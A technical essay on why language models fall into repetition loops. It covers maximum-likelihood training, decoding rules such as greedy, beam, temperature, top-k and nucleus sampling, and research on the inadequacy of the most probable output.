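# Degenerate repetition in language models and what it reveals about training objectives

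## How language models are trained, how they produce text, and what a repetition loop is

Degenerate repetition is a failure in which a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, writes the same thing over and over to no purpose. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives typical examples from a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model continued short passages from articles outside its training set, writing a hundred words and punctuation marks for each. After a passage about an aircraft about to crash, it repeated a line of dialogue, "We're going to crash", until the output reached its limit. After a passage listing the languages in a song's lyrics, it alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" for a while and then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row.

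Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that looping became less severe as models grew and as developers improved the examples used to teach them to follow instructions. It then returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on problems chosen to provoke loops and found them in every model, including 2025 versions of Claude and Gemini. Alibaba's Qwen developers warn users of Qwen3's reasoning mode against always taking the most probable next token, and give "endless repetitions" as one reason.

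Researchers disagree about the cause, and much of the disagreement is over which stage of the process goes wrong.

### Training

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, called the context, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model with a vocabulary of only four words is given the context "So long and thanks for". It assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. An autoregressive model generates text by repeating this step. The program picks a token, adds it to the context and computes the probabilities again.

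The probability of a whole text follows from the single steps. For a text x made of n tokens, the model's probability q is

q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any distribution over texts has such a factorization, so writing from left to right, one token at a time, does not by itself introduce any error.

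Developers then set the model's parameters by maximum-likelihood training. They take a large body of text and adjust the parameters, a little at a time, to make this loss as small as possible:

L = − Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t in every training text. If the next word is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, that position adds 0.82 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the next word had been "that", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the position would have added 2.53. The higher the probability the model gave the token that occurred, the less that position adds. The other tokens affect the loss only indirectly, because probability assigned to them is not available for the one that occurred.

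During training, the context is always the human author's text. If the model gives "all" the highest probability at some point but the author wrote "the", the procedure records the loss for "the", discards "all", and moves to the next position with "the" in the context. Engineers call this teacher forcing. It is efficient because a computer can score all the positions of a text at once, but it doesn't train the model to continue its own output. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between training and generation exposure bias, and some of them think it causes loops.

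The minimum of the loss has an exact description. Regard the training text as a sample from some probability distribution p over texts, the training distribution. As the amount of text grows, the average loss per text approaches a quantity called the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = − Σ p(x) log q(x)

with the sum now running over all possible texts. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

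H(p, q) = − Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the training distribution, which does not depend on q, so changing the model cannot affect it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. Azimzadeh gives the same identity in a note on maximum likelihood, and the textbook chapter *Cross-Entropy, KL Divergence, and Maximum Likelihood* shows that minimizing the cross-entropy, minimizing this divergence and maximizing the likelihood are equivalent. A model that reached the minimum would match the training distribution exactly. Texts sampled from it at random would therefore contain loops as often as the training text does, which for Wikipedia is almost never.

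Real models do not reach the minimum, and some errors raise the loss much more than others. The divergence weights each text by p(x), how often people write it. If the model gives almost no probability to a text that people do write, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is enormous and so is the penalty. The opposite mistake, giving probability to texts that people never write, adds little to the loss. Suppose that loops never occur in the training distribution, and that a model assigns 1% of its probability to looping texts while keeping everything else in proportion. Every genuine text then receives 99% of the probability it should have, which adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss for a whole text. For a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.0001 per token, far too little to show up in an ordinary evaluation.

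Developers usually report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The model that Welleck and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 25.64 on Wikipedia text outside its training set, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 26 words at each step. Low perplexity on human text is the mark of a good model, but low perplexity on the model's own output can accompany repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports both measurements for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under the model. Text that the model produced by taking the most probable token at every step had a perplexity of 1.50, close to the minimum of 1, and much of that text was repetition.

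### Producing text

A trained model outputs only probabilities. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, uses each set of probabilities to choose a token.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It involves no chance, so the same model and context always produce the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners avoid it with large language models because the output is generic and often repetitive.

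Greedy decoding can also fail to find the most probable text. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most likely second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text beginning with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends each of them with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps a fixed number of the best, called the beam size. A beam size of two would find the better text in this example, while a beam size of one is equivalent to greedy decoding. Neither method is guaranteed to find the mode, the single most probable text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 100 tokens, too many to search.

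Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than trying to find the mode. In the textbook example, "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about one time in three. If a model matched the training distribution perfectly, pure sampling would produce text just like the training text. Actual models produce worse text this way. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a vocabulary contains many odd, improbable tokens, whose combined probability is high enough that pure sampling occasionally picks one and spoils the sentence. Truncation rules such as top-k and nucleus sampling avoid this by setting the probability of all but the most likely tokens to zero.

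Temperature is a more gradual adjustment. Write uᵢ for the score that the model gives to token i before converting scores into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of token i becomes

exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Dividing by a smaller number widens the gaps between scores and so favours the leading tokens, and dividing by a larger number narrows them. Jurafsky and Martin work out the effect for their four words:

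| Word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The model's scores are the same in every column. At T = 1, "all" is a third more probable than "the", and at T = 0.1, about twenty times more probable. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding, which is why papers often write "temperature 0" when they mean greedy.

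### What counts as a loop

A repetition loop is output that repeats the same span over and over with no purpose. The span can be a single token, like "Portuguese" with its comma, or a phrase or sentence, like the line about crashing. It can also be a template whose details change with each repetition. Welleck and colleagues gave their model a passage about a basketball player's career-high score, and it continued with a string of honours in which he was named to one team on January 3, 2012, to another on February 3, and again on February 5. Each sentence is grammatical and could appear in a real article, so the failure is visible only when the sentences are read together.

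Reasoning models can also repeat the same content in different words. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, a competition problem about grouping twelve letters into two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The model counted the groupings correctly, then explained over and over, in slightly different terms, that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. Eventually the wording stopped changing and the model repeated one clause verbatim. On another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake again, several times. The second case is arguably more interesting because each pass contains real steps of argument.

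Duan and colleagues also found that meaning repeats before wording. They took the model's internal representation of each sentence it wrote, sorted these into 200 groups by similarity, and tracked the sequence of groups through the text. The sequence began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, and exact repetition came later. They show this for representative cases from two models, so how general the pattern is remains unclear. They also distinguish loops of statements from loops of digits, which occur in tasks such as long division.

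A model that can act as well as write may also repeat actions. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, one user describes a model that called the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times, making the same remark before each call. This is a single report with no logs attached, but it fits the pattern of a repetition loop.

Some other faults, such as blandness, look similar to looping but may have different causes. Holtzman and colleagues list blandness, incoherence and looping as separate ways for text to go wrong, and a bland paragraph need not repeat a single phrase. Blandness shows up instead as a narrower vocabulary. On text outside the training set, the top predictions of the model trained by Welleck and colleagues used about 11,600 different words, compared with 18,900 in the human-written text.

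A model can also give the same answer to everyone. In TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), presenter Mikah Sargent opened five fresh ChatGPT conversations and asked each time for a message cancelling dinner with a friend. All five replies apologized and cancelled, none gave a reason, and two were identical. No single message repeats itself, so this is not a repetition loop. Researchers measure this sameness by comparing outputs with one another. One such score, Self-BLEU, rises as each output shares more short spans with the others. Holtzman and colleagues measured it at 0.31 for human text and 0.50 for greedy output from GPT-2.

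Repetition often has a purpose. A song has a chorus, a file in the data format JSON uses the same field names in every record, and a user may ask for a word fifty times. Ordinary prose also repeats words; in the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared among the preceding 128. The definition therefore needs the qualification "with no purpose", which is the hardest part to measure.

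### Measuring repetition

The commonest measure looks at short spans. For spans of four tokens, Welleck and colleagues define

seq-rep-4 = 1 − (number of distinct four-token spans) / (total number of four-token spans)

The ten words "the dog ran and the dog ran and the dog" contain seven overlapping four-word spans, counting each word as a token. The last three spans repeat the first three, so only four of the seven are distinct, and the score is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. Ten words with no repeated span would score 0. The crash continuation scored 0.787, the Portuguese one 0.744, and the basketball template 0.277. Averaged over the test set, the model's greedy continuations scored 0.442 and human continuations 0.006.

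A gap that wide clearly shows that something is wrong, but the measure can miss repetition. The template scored low because its dates and team names interrupted the repeated four-word spans, and a model that restated one idea in new words each time could score 0. If a reasoning model writes 29,000 tokens of varied text and then loops for 1,000, the score is only about 0.03, although the run has failed. An average of 0.442 could mean either that almost half the outputs consist entirely of loops or that nearly all of them loop in part.

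Welleck and colleagues also measured repetition in the model's predictions on human-written text. At each position, they checked whether the word the model rated most probable had occurred in the preceding 128 words. It had 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote. The model's earlier output cannot explain the excess, because every context was human-written. However, the excess is weaker evidence of a faulty model than it may seem, because the test compares the single most probable word with the word that came next. The most probable word is very often a common one like "the", which will usually have occurred already, so even a perfect model might show some excess.

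For long chains of reasoning, Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some span of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. For ordinary instruction-following models, which write less, they require 10 appearances. The criterion is deliberately strict. When they tried spans of 10 tokens and 10 appearances, the share of looping responses from one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49% under greedy decoding. They read responses that met only the looser criterion and found that nearly all were harmless, typically repeating the same algebraic expression through many lines of a calculation.

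This strict definition misses some real loops. The models in that study could write at most 30,000 tokens, so a passage of more than 1,500 tokens could not occur 20 times. The definition also misses loops in which a number changes at least once every 30 tokens, and loops that the model rewords on every round. It would not have counted the divisibility problem above if the model had only repeated its mistaken derivation in new words.

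Duan and colleagues count a numerical loop when the repeating stretch is longer than 500 tokens, because none of their problems calls for more than 500 digits. Some such limit is unavoidable because correct arithmetic can also repeat, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7, where the digits 142857 recur forever. Of these criteria, only this one depends on what the user asked for, and that is possible only because the answers have a known maximum length. Open-ended writing has no such maximum, so someone still has to read the output to judge whether the repetition is appropriate.

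### Where the fault may lie

In 2019 Welleck and colleagues described the cause of degenerate text as unknown and listed existing explanations. One was that the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, might favour repetition. Another was some property of human language. A third was that training on a fixed body of text leaves out what people use language for. They themselves attributed the problem to the likelihood loss. Pipis and colleagues, writing about reasoning models, instead blame errors in learning, meaning differences between the training distribution and the distribution the model learns.

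These answers are easier to compare if we separate the process into four parts: the training text, the objective, the learning and the decoding rule. The decoding rule alone can produce a loop. For example, suppose a diary records each day as either "sunny" or "rain", with a 60% chance of sun each day regardless of the weather the day before. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would still write "sunny" forever under greedy decoding, because "sunny" is always the more likely entry. Pure sampling from the same model would produce a believable diary. So a loop under greedy decoding does not show that the model has learned anything wrong. But if pure sampling produces loops more often than they occur in the training text, the model's probabilities must differ from the training distribution.

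It is harder to separate flaws in the objective from errors in learning, because a model that minimized the loss exactly would match the training distribution. In one sense, every departure from that distribution is an error in learning. The objective is still at fault if the remaining errors barely raise the loss, like the 1% of probability placed on loops in the example above, or if people want something other than an imitation of the training text.

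| Possible place of fault | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Training text | Models loop less when developers remove repetition from the text and change nothing else. |
| Objective | Models with the same training text and similar perplexity loop at very different rates after training with different losses. |
| Learning | A student model loops much more than the teacher model whose outputs it learned from, under the same decoding rule. |
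| Decoding rule | One model, with its parameters fixed, loops under one rule and hardly at all under another. |

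## Why the most probable text is unlike human text

The most probable sequence can be one that almost never occurs, like the diary that reads "sunny" forever. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

### The mode and the typical set

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result on every flip. That sequence is the mode, but its probability is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ · 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. However, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so together they account for about 8% of all sets of 100 flips. About 97% of sets contain between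 50 and 70 heads.

Information theory gives a precise way to describe the runs that do occur. The information content of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rarer outcomes carry more. With natural logarithms, heads carries 0.51 and tails 0.92. Averaging these in proportion to how often they occur gives the coin's entropy, H, which is 0.67 per flip. A sequence with 60 heads carries 67.3 in total, exactly the expected amount for 100 flips, while 100 heads carries only 51.1. The typical set contains every sequence y of length T whose information content per flip is close to the entropy:

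| −(1/T) log p(y) − H | < ε

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. However small ε is, almost every run falls inside the set once T is large enough. The run of 100 heads falls outside if ε is below 0.16. Greedy decoding would still produce that run from a perfect model of the coin, so the loop would not prove the model wrong, just as it would not in the diary example.

The gap between the most probable output and a typical one is far wider for language. At the perplexities that Holtzman and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Large, a greedy text of 100 tokens would be more than 10⁹¹ times as probable as a human one. Pure sampling would still produce that greedy text only about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

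*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes why sampling does not pick the most probable word from why picking it would be undesirable. The coin example explains only the first. Coin flips also don't depend on earlier flips, whereas a writer who has just written the same sentence three times will usually not write it a fourth time. A perfect model of such writers would therefore lower the sentence's probability, and greedy decoding might then leave the loop. The coin example shows that a correct model can loop, but it doesn't establish whether a correct model of English would.

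### The empty translation

Finding a language model's most probable text is usually impossible, but translations are short enough to allow it in many cases. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search for neural machine translation (NMT). Beam search first supplies a complete translation and its probability. The program then builds other translations token by token, and abandons each one as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This can't miss the most probable translation, because adding a token never raises a text's probability.

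They applied the search to a standard model translating 2,169 English sentences into German. The BLEU scores in the table below measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, meaning the model ended the sentence before producing a word. This was true of almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gave usable translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones, and even a beam of 100 missed them for 54% of sentences.

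Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which in their view needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work. They traced the problem to a general bias towards short outputs. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many clustered between 30% and 50% of its length. But when they fixed the length at that of the human translation, the most probable translations were good. Exact search, which finds these translations, scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search on the roughly half of the test set where they could run it.

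Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decoding rule instead. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding means choosing the mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of every test sentence by pure sampling. On held-out sentences, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7% and 29% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For those inputs, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples, so it was rare even though it may well have been the mode.

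The rest of the probability was spread over many translations. On average, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples together accounted for between 16% and 58% of the total. For Nepali and Sinhala text from outside the training domain, they accounted for less than 1%, and the samples included the beam search output for fewer than one sentence in ten. Sampled translations had roughly the right lengths and word frequencies, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". They call this the inadequacy of the mode, and argue that it makes a bad mode poor evidence against either the model or maximum-likelihood training.

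I find no fault with this as a criticism of mode-seeking, but it only partly clears the model.

On the held-out sentences, the figures imply between one and four empty translations in every 10,000 samples, which may still be more than the training text would justify. Single samples were also worse than beam search output on the test sets, averaging 22.4 against 28.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation.

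Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend a rule that uses the whole distribution, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The program draws S samples and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

y* = argmaxₕ (1/S) Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

where h runs over the samples and u measures similarity. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it scores badly however probable it is. With 30 samples, the rule scored 28.8 on the test sets, about level with beam search, although it trailed on German. The comparison favours it somewhat, because METEOR both chose the translations and graded them. Choosing the mode is the special case in which u is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. That would make sense only if a translation with one word changed were worthless.

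### Why people do not write the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues found that human text is much less probable per token than the text beam search produces. They therefore rejected the explanation that beam search had failed to find better text with higher probability. People rarely write several highly predictable words in a row before choosing a less predictable, more informative one.

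"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that the difference between human text and the most probable text is intrinsic to human language. It cites the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation describe how speakers cooperate. It reads these maxims as showing that people avoid stating the obvious, so nobody has a reason to write a text in which every word is as predictable as possible. The paper also predicts that larger models and better architectures are unlikely to solve the problem if developers keep training them one word at a time, because such models must "favor the lowest common denominator".

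The conjecture is plausible, but it explains less than it seems to. Typical sequences of flips of a biased coin also differ from the most probable sequence, although nobody is trying to be informative. Predicting one word at a time doesn't prevent a model from learning that people avoid the obvious, since the chain rule can represent any distribution over texts. If people avoid repeating themselves, a model that had fully learned this would give another repetition a low probability, and greedy decoding would be less likely to loop. Grice's principle can therefore explain why people don't loop, but it suggests that models that loop have learned human text imperfectly.

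Pipis and colleagues reported that the larger models looped less, but those models also had better instruction data, so the prediction has not been cleanly tested.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned the idea that people aim to be informative into a testable hypothesis. They write the information content of a text y under a model q as I(y) = −log q(y). Their hypothesis is that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of human language, H(p):

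H(p) − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

Text below this range is dull, and text above it is hard to follow. Nobody knows p, so a model that approximates it takes its place.

To test this, they generated stories with a version of GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, BART, using seven or so decoding methods, and asked people to rate the results. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. For stories, the information content of both the human texts and the best-rated outputs clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated outputs tended to contain much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation, and the measure ignores how information is spread through a text, so a text that was half loop and half gibberish could have exactly the right total.

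*Locally Typical Sampling* addresses this by applying the criterion to each word rather than to the whole text. Each word's information content should be close to the entropy of the model's predictions at that point. In human text, the differences between the two values cluster near zero, and the paper bases a decoding rule on this. But the coin shows that the criterion can't rule out every loop. Heads has an information content of 0.51 and tails 0.92, so heads is closer to the entropy of 0.67. Any tolerance wide enough to allow tails also allows 100 heads in a row.

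The theorem behind the typical set assumes a process that can always return to any state and whose statistics stay the same over time. A language model that stops for good after an end marker does not meet these conditions, so Meister and colleagues use typicality as a guide rather than as a proof. If the conditions were met, pure sampling from a perfect model would produce typical text anyway, so enforcing typicality in the decoding rule is useful mainly because real models have errors.

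### How a little bad training text can spoil the mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, agree that a perfect model can have a bad mode, but they blame contamination in the training text. Suppose that an input has N good outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would give each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad ones become the most probable when

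ε > 10 / (N + 10)

Suppose each task has ten bad outputs, all equally likely, and that its good outputs are also equally likely. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a third of the training examples would have to be bad for a bad translation to be as probable as a good one. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, a share of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one example in a trillion were bad, pure sampling would produce a bad abstract about once in a trillion attempts, while a perfect search for the most probable abstract would produce one every time.

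Other kinds of noise harm samples but not the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of excellent 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. Only about one sample in 38,000 from a perfect model would be free of errors, but the mode would have none. Errors that take many forms hurt sampling, while errors that keep taking the same few forms, such as an empty reply or a copy of the input, hurt mode-seeking.

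They then searched for the exact modes of several models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA-7B, a general model not trained to follow instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were trained to do so. Many of LLaMA's non-empty modes repeated the prompt. Longer inputs had empty modes more often, even though the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability for them. The number of good translations grows exponentially with length, and the probability of the empty output fell much more slowly.

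If a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should leave a good output as the mode. Yoshida and colleagues therefore search for the most probable output with a chosen property, such as a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the mode was an empty translation, with a probability of about one in 2,700. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died", and the most probable twelve-token one was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty translation was only about five times as probable as the twelve-token one. Across the translation and story models, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient.

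For LLaMA-7B, length alone was not enough, so a trained classifier steered beam search away from bad outputs. Human raters preferred the steered output 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is weaker support for the theory because the classifier learned from a model that scores general answer quality. As the paper acknowledges, it may therefore have improved the output in ways unrelated to removing degenerate text.

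In a later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but disputes that the mode's tiny probability makes it useless. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts also has a tiny probability, yet any of them would be acceptable.

This work leaves a gap on repetition loops. The exact modes were mostly empty outputs or copies of the prompt, and the search for modes of a given length stopped at twelve tokens, which is too short for most loops to develop. The most probable 500-token text may still be a loop, and excluding it may require a property other than length. Holtzman and colleagues found that with beams of 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt instead of looping, which suggests that loops are not the overall mode.

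### Search in better models

A better model does not necessarily have a better mode. For the mode to improve, the probability of degenerate outputs has to fall faster than the number of good outputs rises, and open-ended writing has an enormous number of good outputs. This condition is easier to meet in tasks with few good answers. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. In translation, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a beam of three to five typically beats greedy decoding, but quality falls beyond a certain beam size.

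Recent work on reasoning moves part of the way towards the mode. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each whole text to a power α, rescales the results to add up to one, and samples from them. At α = 1 this is pure sampling, and as α grows it approaches the mode. For independent coin flips, this is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/α. For language the two differ, because temperature adjusts each next-token distribution separately. Suppose 40% of texts begin with A and all continue in the same way, while 60% begin with B and split evenly among three continuations. With α = 2, the texts beginning with A have a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and those beginning with B have a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is the likelier start. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token instead, giving A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36,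 so B is likelier.

Sampling from this distribution directly would require adding up the weights of all possible texts. Karan and Du's program instead generates a draft, picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the relative probabilities of the two versions. On mathematics, programming and science questions, the method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. So for these tasks, more probable texts are often better.

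Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out when this holds. Let P be the chance that a sampled response is correct, and δ the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, both measured at the current α. Then

dP/dα = P (1 − P) δ

A higher power α helps when correct responses are more probable on average than incorrect ones, and hurts when they are less probable. As α grows without limit, δ approaches the difference between the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one. An empty or looping response counts as incorrect, so one such response can ruin the result if it is probable enough, as in Yoshida and colleagues' argument. The best power varied widely across 20 mathematics problems. One problem needed α = 16, while another reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. Of the fixed values tested, α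 = 2 came closest on average to the best choice for each problem.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) recommends using probability only to filter out bad answers, not maximizing it. Its tests on mathematics and common-sense questions accepted answers above a log-probability threshold. Raising the threshold to about −2.5 separated right answers from wrong ones better, but raising it past −1.0 made the separation worse. This decline is weak evidence against high-probability answers, because a very strict threshold also rejects many correct ones.

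Another proposal changes what the search should maximize. A reasoning model can reach the same answer by many routes, and sharpening the probabilities of whole texts makes those routes compete with one another. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes adding up the probabilities of all the routes to each answer and sharpening the totals instead. The same change would fix the coin example, because the most probable number of heads is 60 even though the most probable sequence is 100 heads.

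## Sampling methods: temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and later rules

If the most probable text is a poor target, the obvious alternative is pure sampling. Pure sampling from GPT-2 Large almost never produces loops, but much of the text makes little sense. One continuation that Holtzman and colleagues print contains an invented word, "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird.

### The unreliable tail

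Sampling from a model's full distribution can produce incoherent text because the vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens, each with a very small probability. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the unreliable tail. If 40,000 of them each have a probability of one in four million, the chance of sampling one is 1% at each step, and a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

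One bad token can spoil the text after it, because it becomes part of the context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) demonstrate this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the same four words in its training text. They mixed its predictions with the uniform distribution, so that any word could occur. Once a sample included a word that had never followed the preceding four, the model had no counts for the next context and drew words almost at random. One sample began as a description of a metabolic disorder and ended in fragments such as "exchanged Volvo compositionsbackground prostate".

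Lowering the temperature reduces the total probability of the tail of unlikely tokens, but it also shifts probability among the good tokens towards the most likely one, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Truncation removes the tail without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

A truncation rule selects a set A of tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

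q′(x) = q(x) / Σ q(y) for x in A

where the sum runs over the tokens y in A. In top-k sampling, A contains the k most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, A is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least p.

Suppose the model assigns six tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, and p is 0.9. The first three probabilities add up to 0.85, which is less than p, and the fourth brings the total to 0.93. Nucleus sampling therefore keeps the first four tokens and divides their probabilities by 0.93.

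| Model's probability | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Top-k, k = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

Top-k and nucleus sampling differ mainly in how they respond to the context. A fixed k is too small where hundreds of words would fit and too large where only one or two would. In the second case, rescaling also raises the probability of the unsuitable tokens that remain. The nucleus grows or shrinks with the context. Hewitt and colleagues report that after the single word "The", nucleus sampling from GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand words. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so with p = 0.95 the nucleus contains only that word.

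### The 2019 comparison

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling and compared it with other decoding rules on GPT-2 Large. They took openings of 1 to 40 tokens from web documents outside the training set and generated 5,000 continuations with each rule. A continuation stopped after 200 tokens, or earlier if the model ended the document. They counted it as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

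They also computed HUSE, a score that combines human and statistical evaluation. For each rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then labeled each text as human or model-written, using only the human ratings and the probability the model gave the text. A score near 1 means the classifier could hardly distinguish the two kinds of text.

| Text or decoding rule | Perplexity | Repetitive texts | HUSE |
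|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Every row uses the same model, so the differences between rows come from the decoding rule. Greedy decoding produced more than 300 times as many repetitive texts as pure sampling. The results are from 2019, and the model was not trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence of how often current models loop.

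Beam search looks better than greedy decoding partly because it produces shorter texts, which have less room for repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams produced less repetition largely for this reason.

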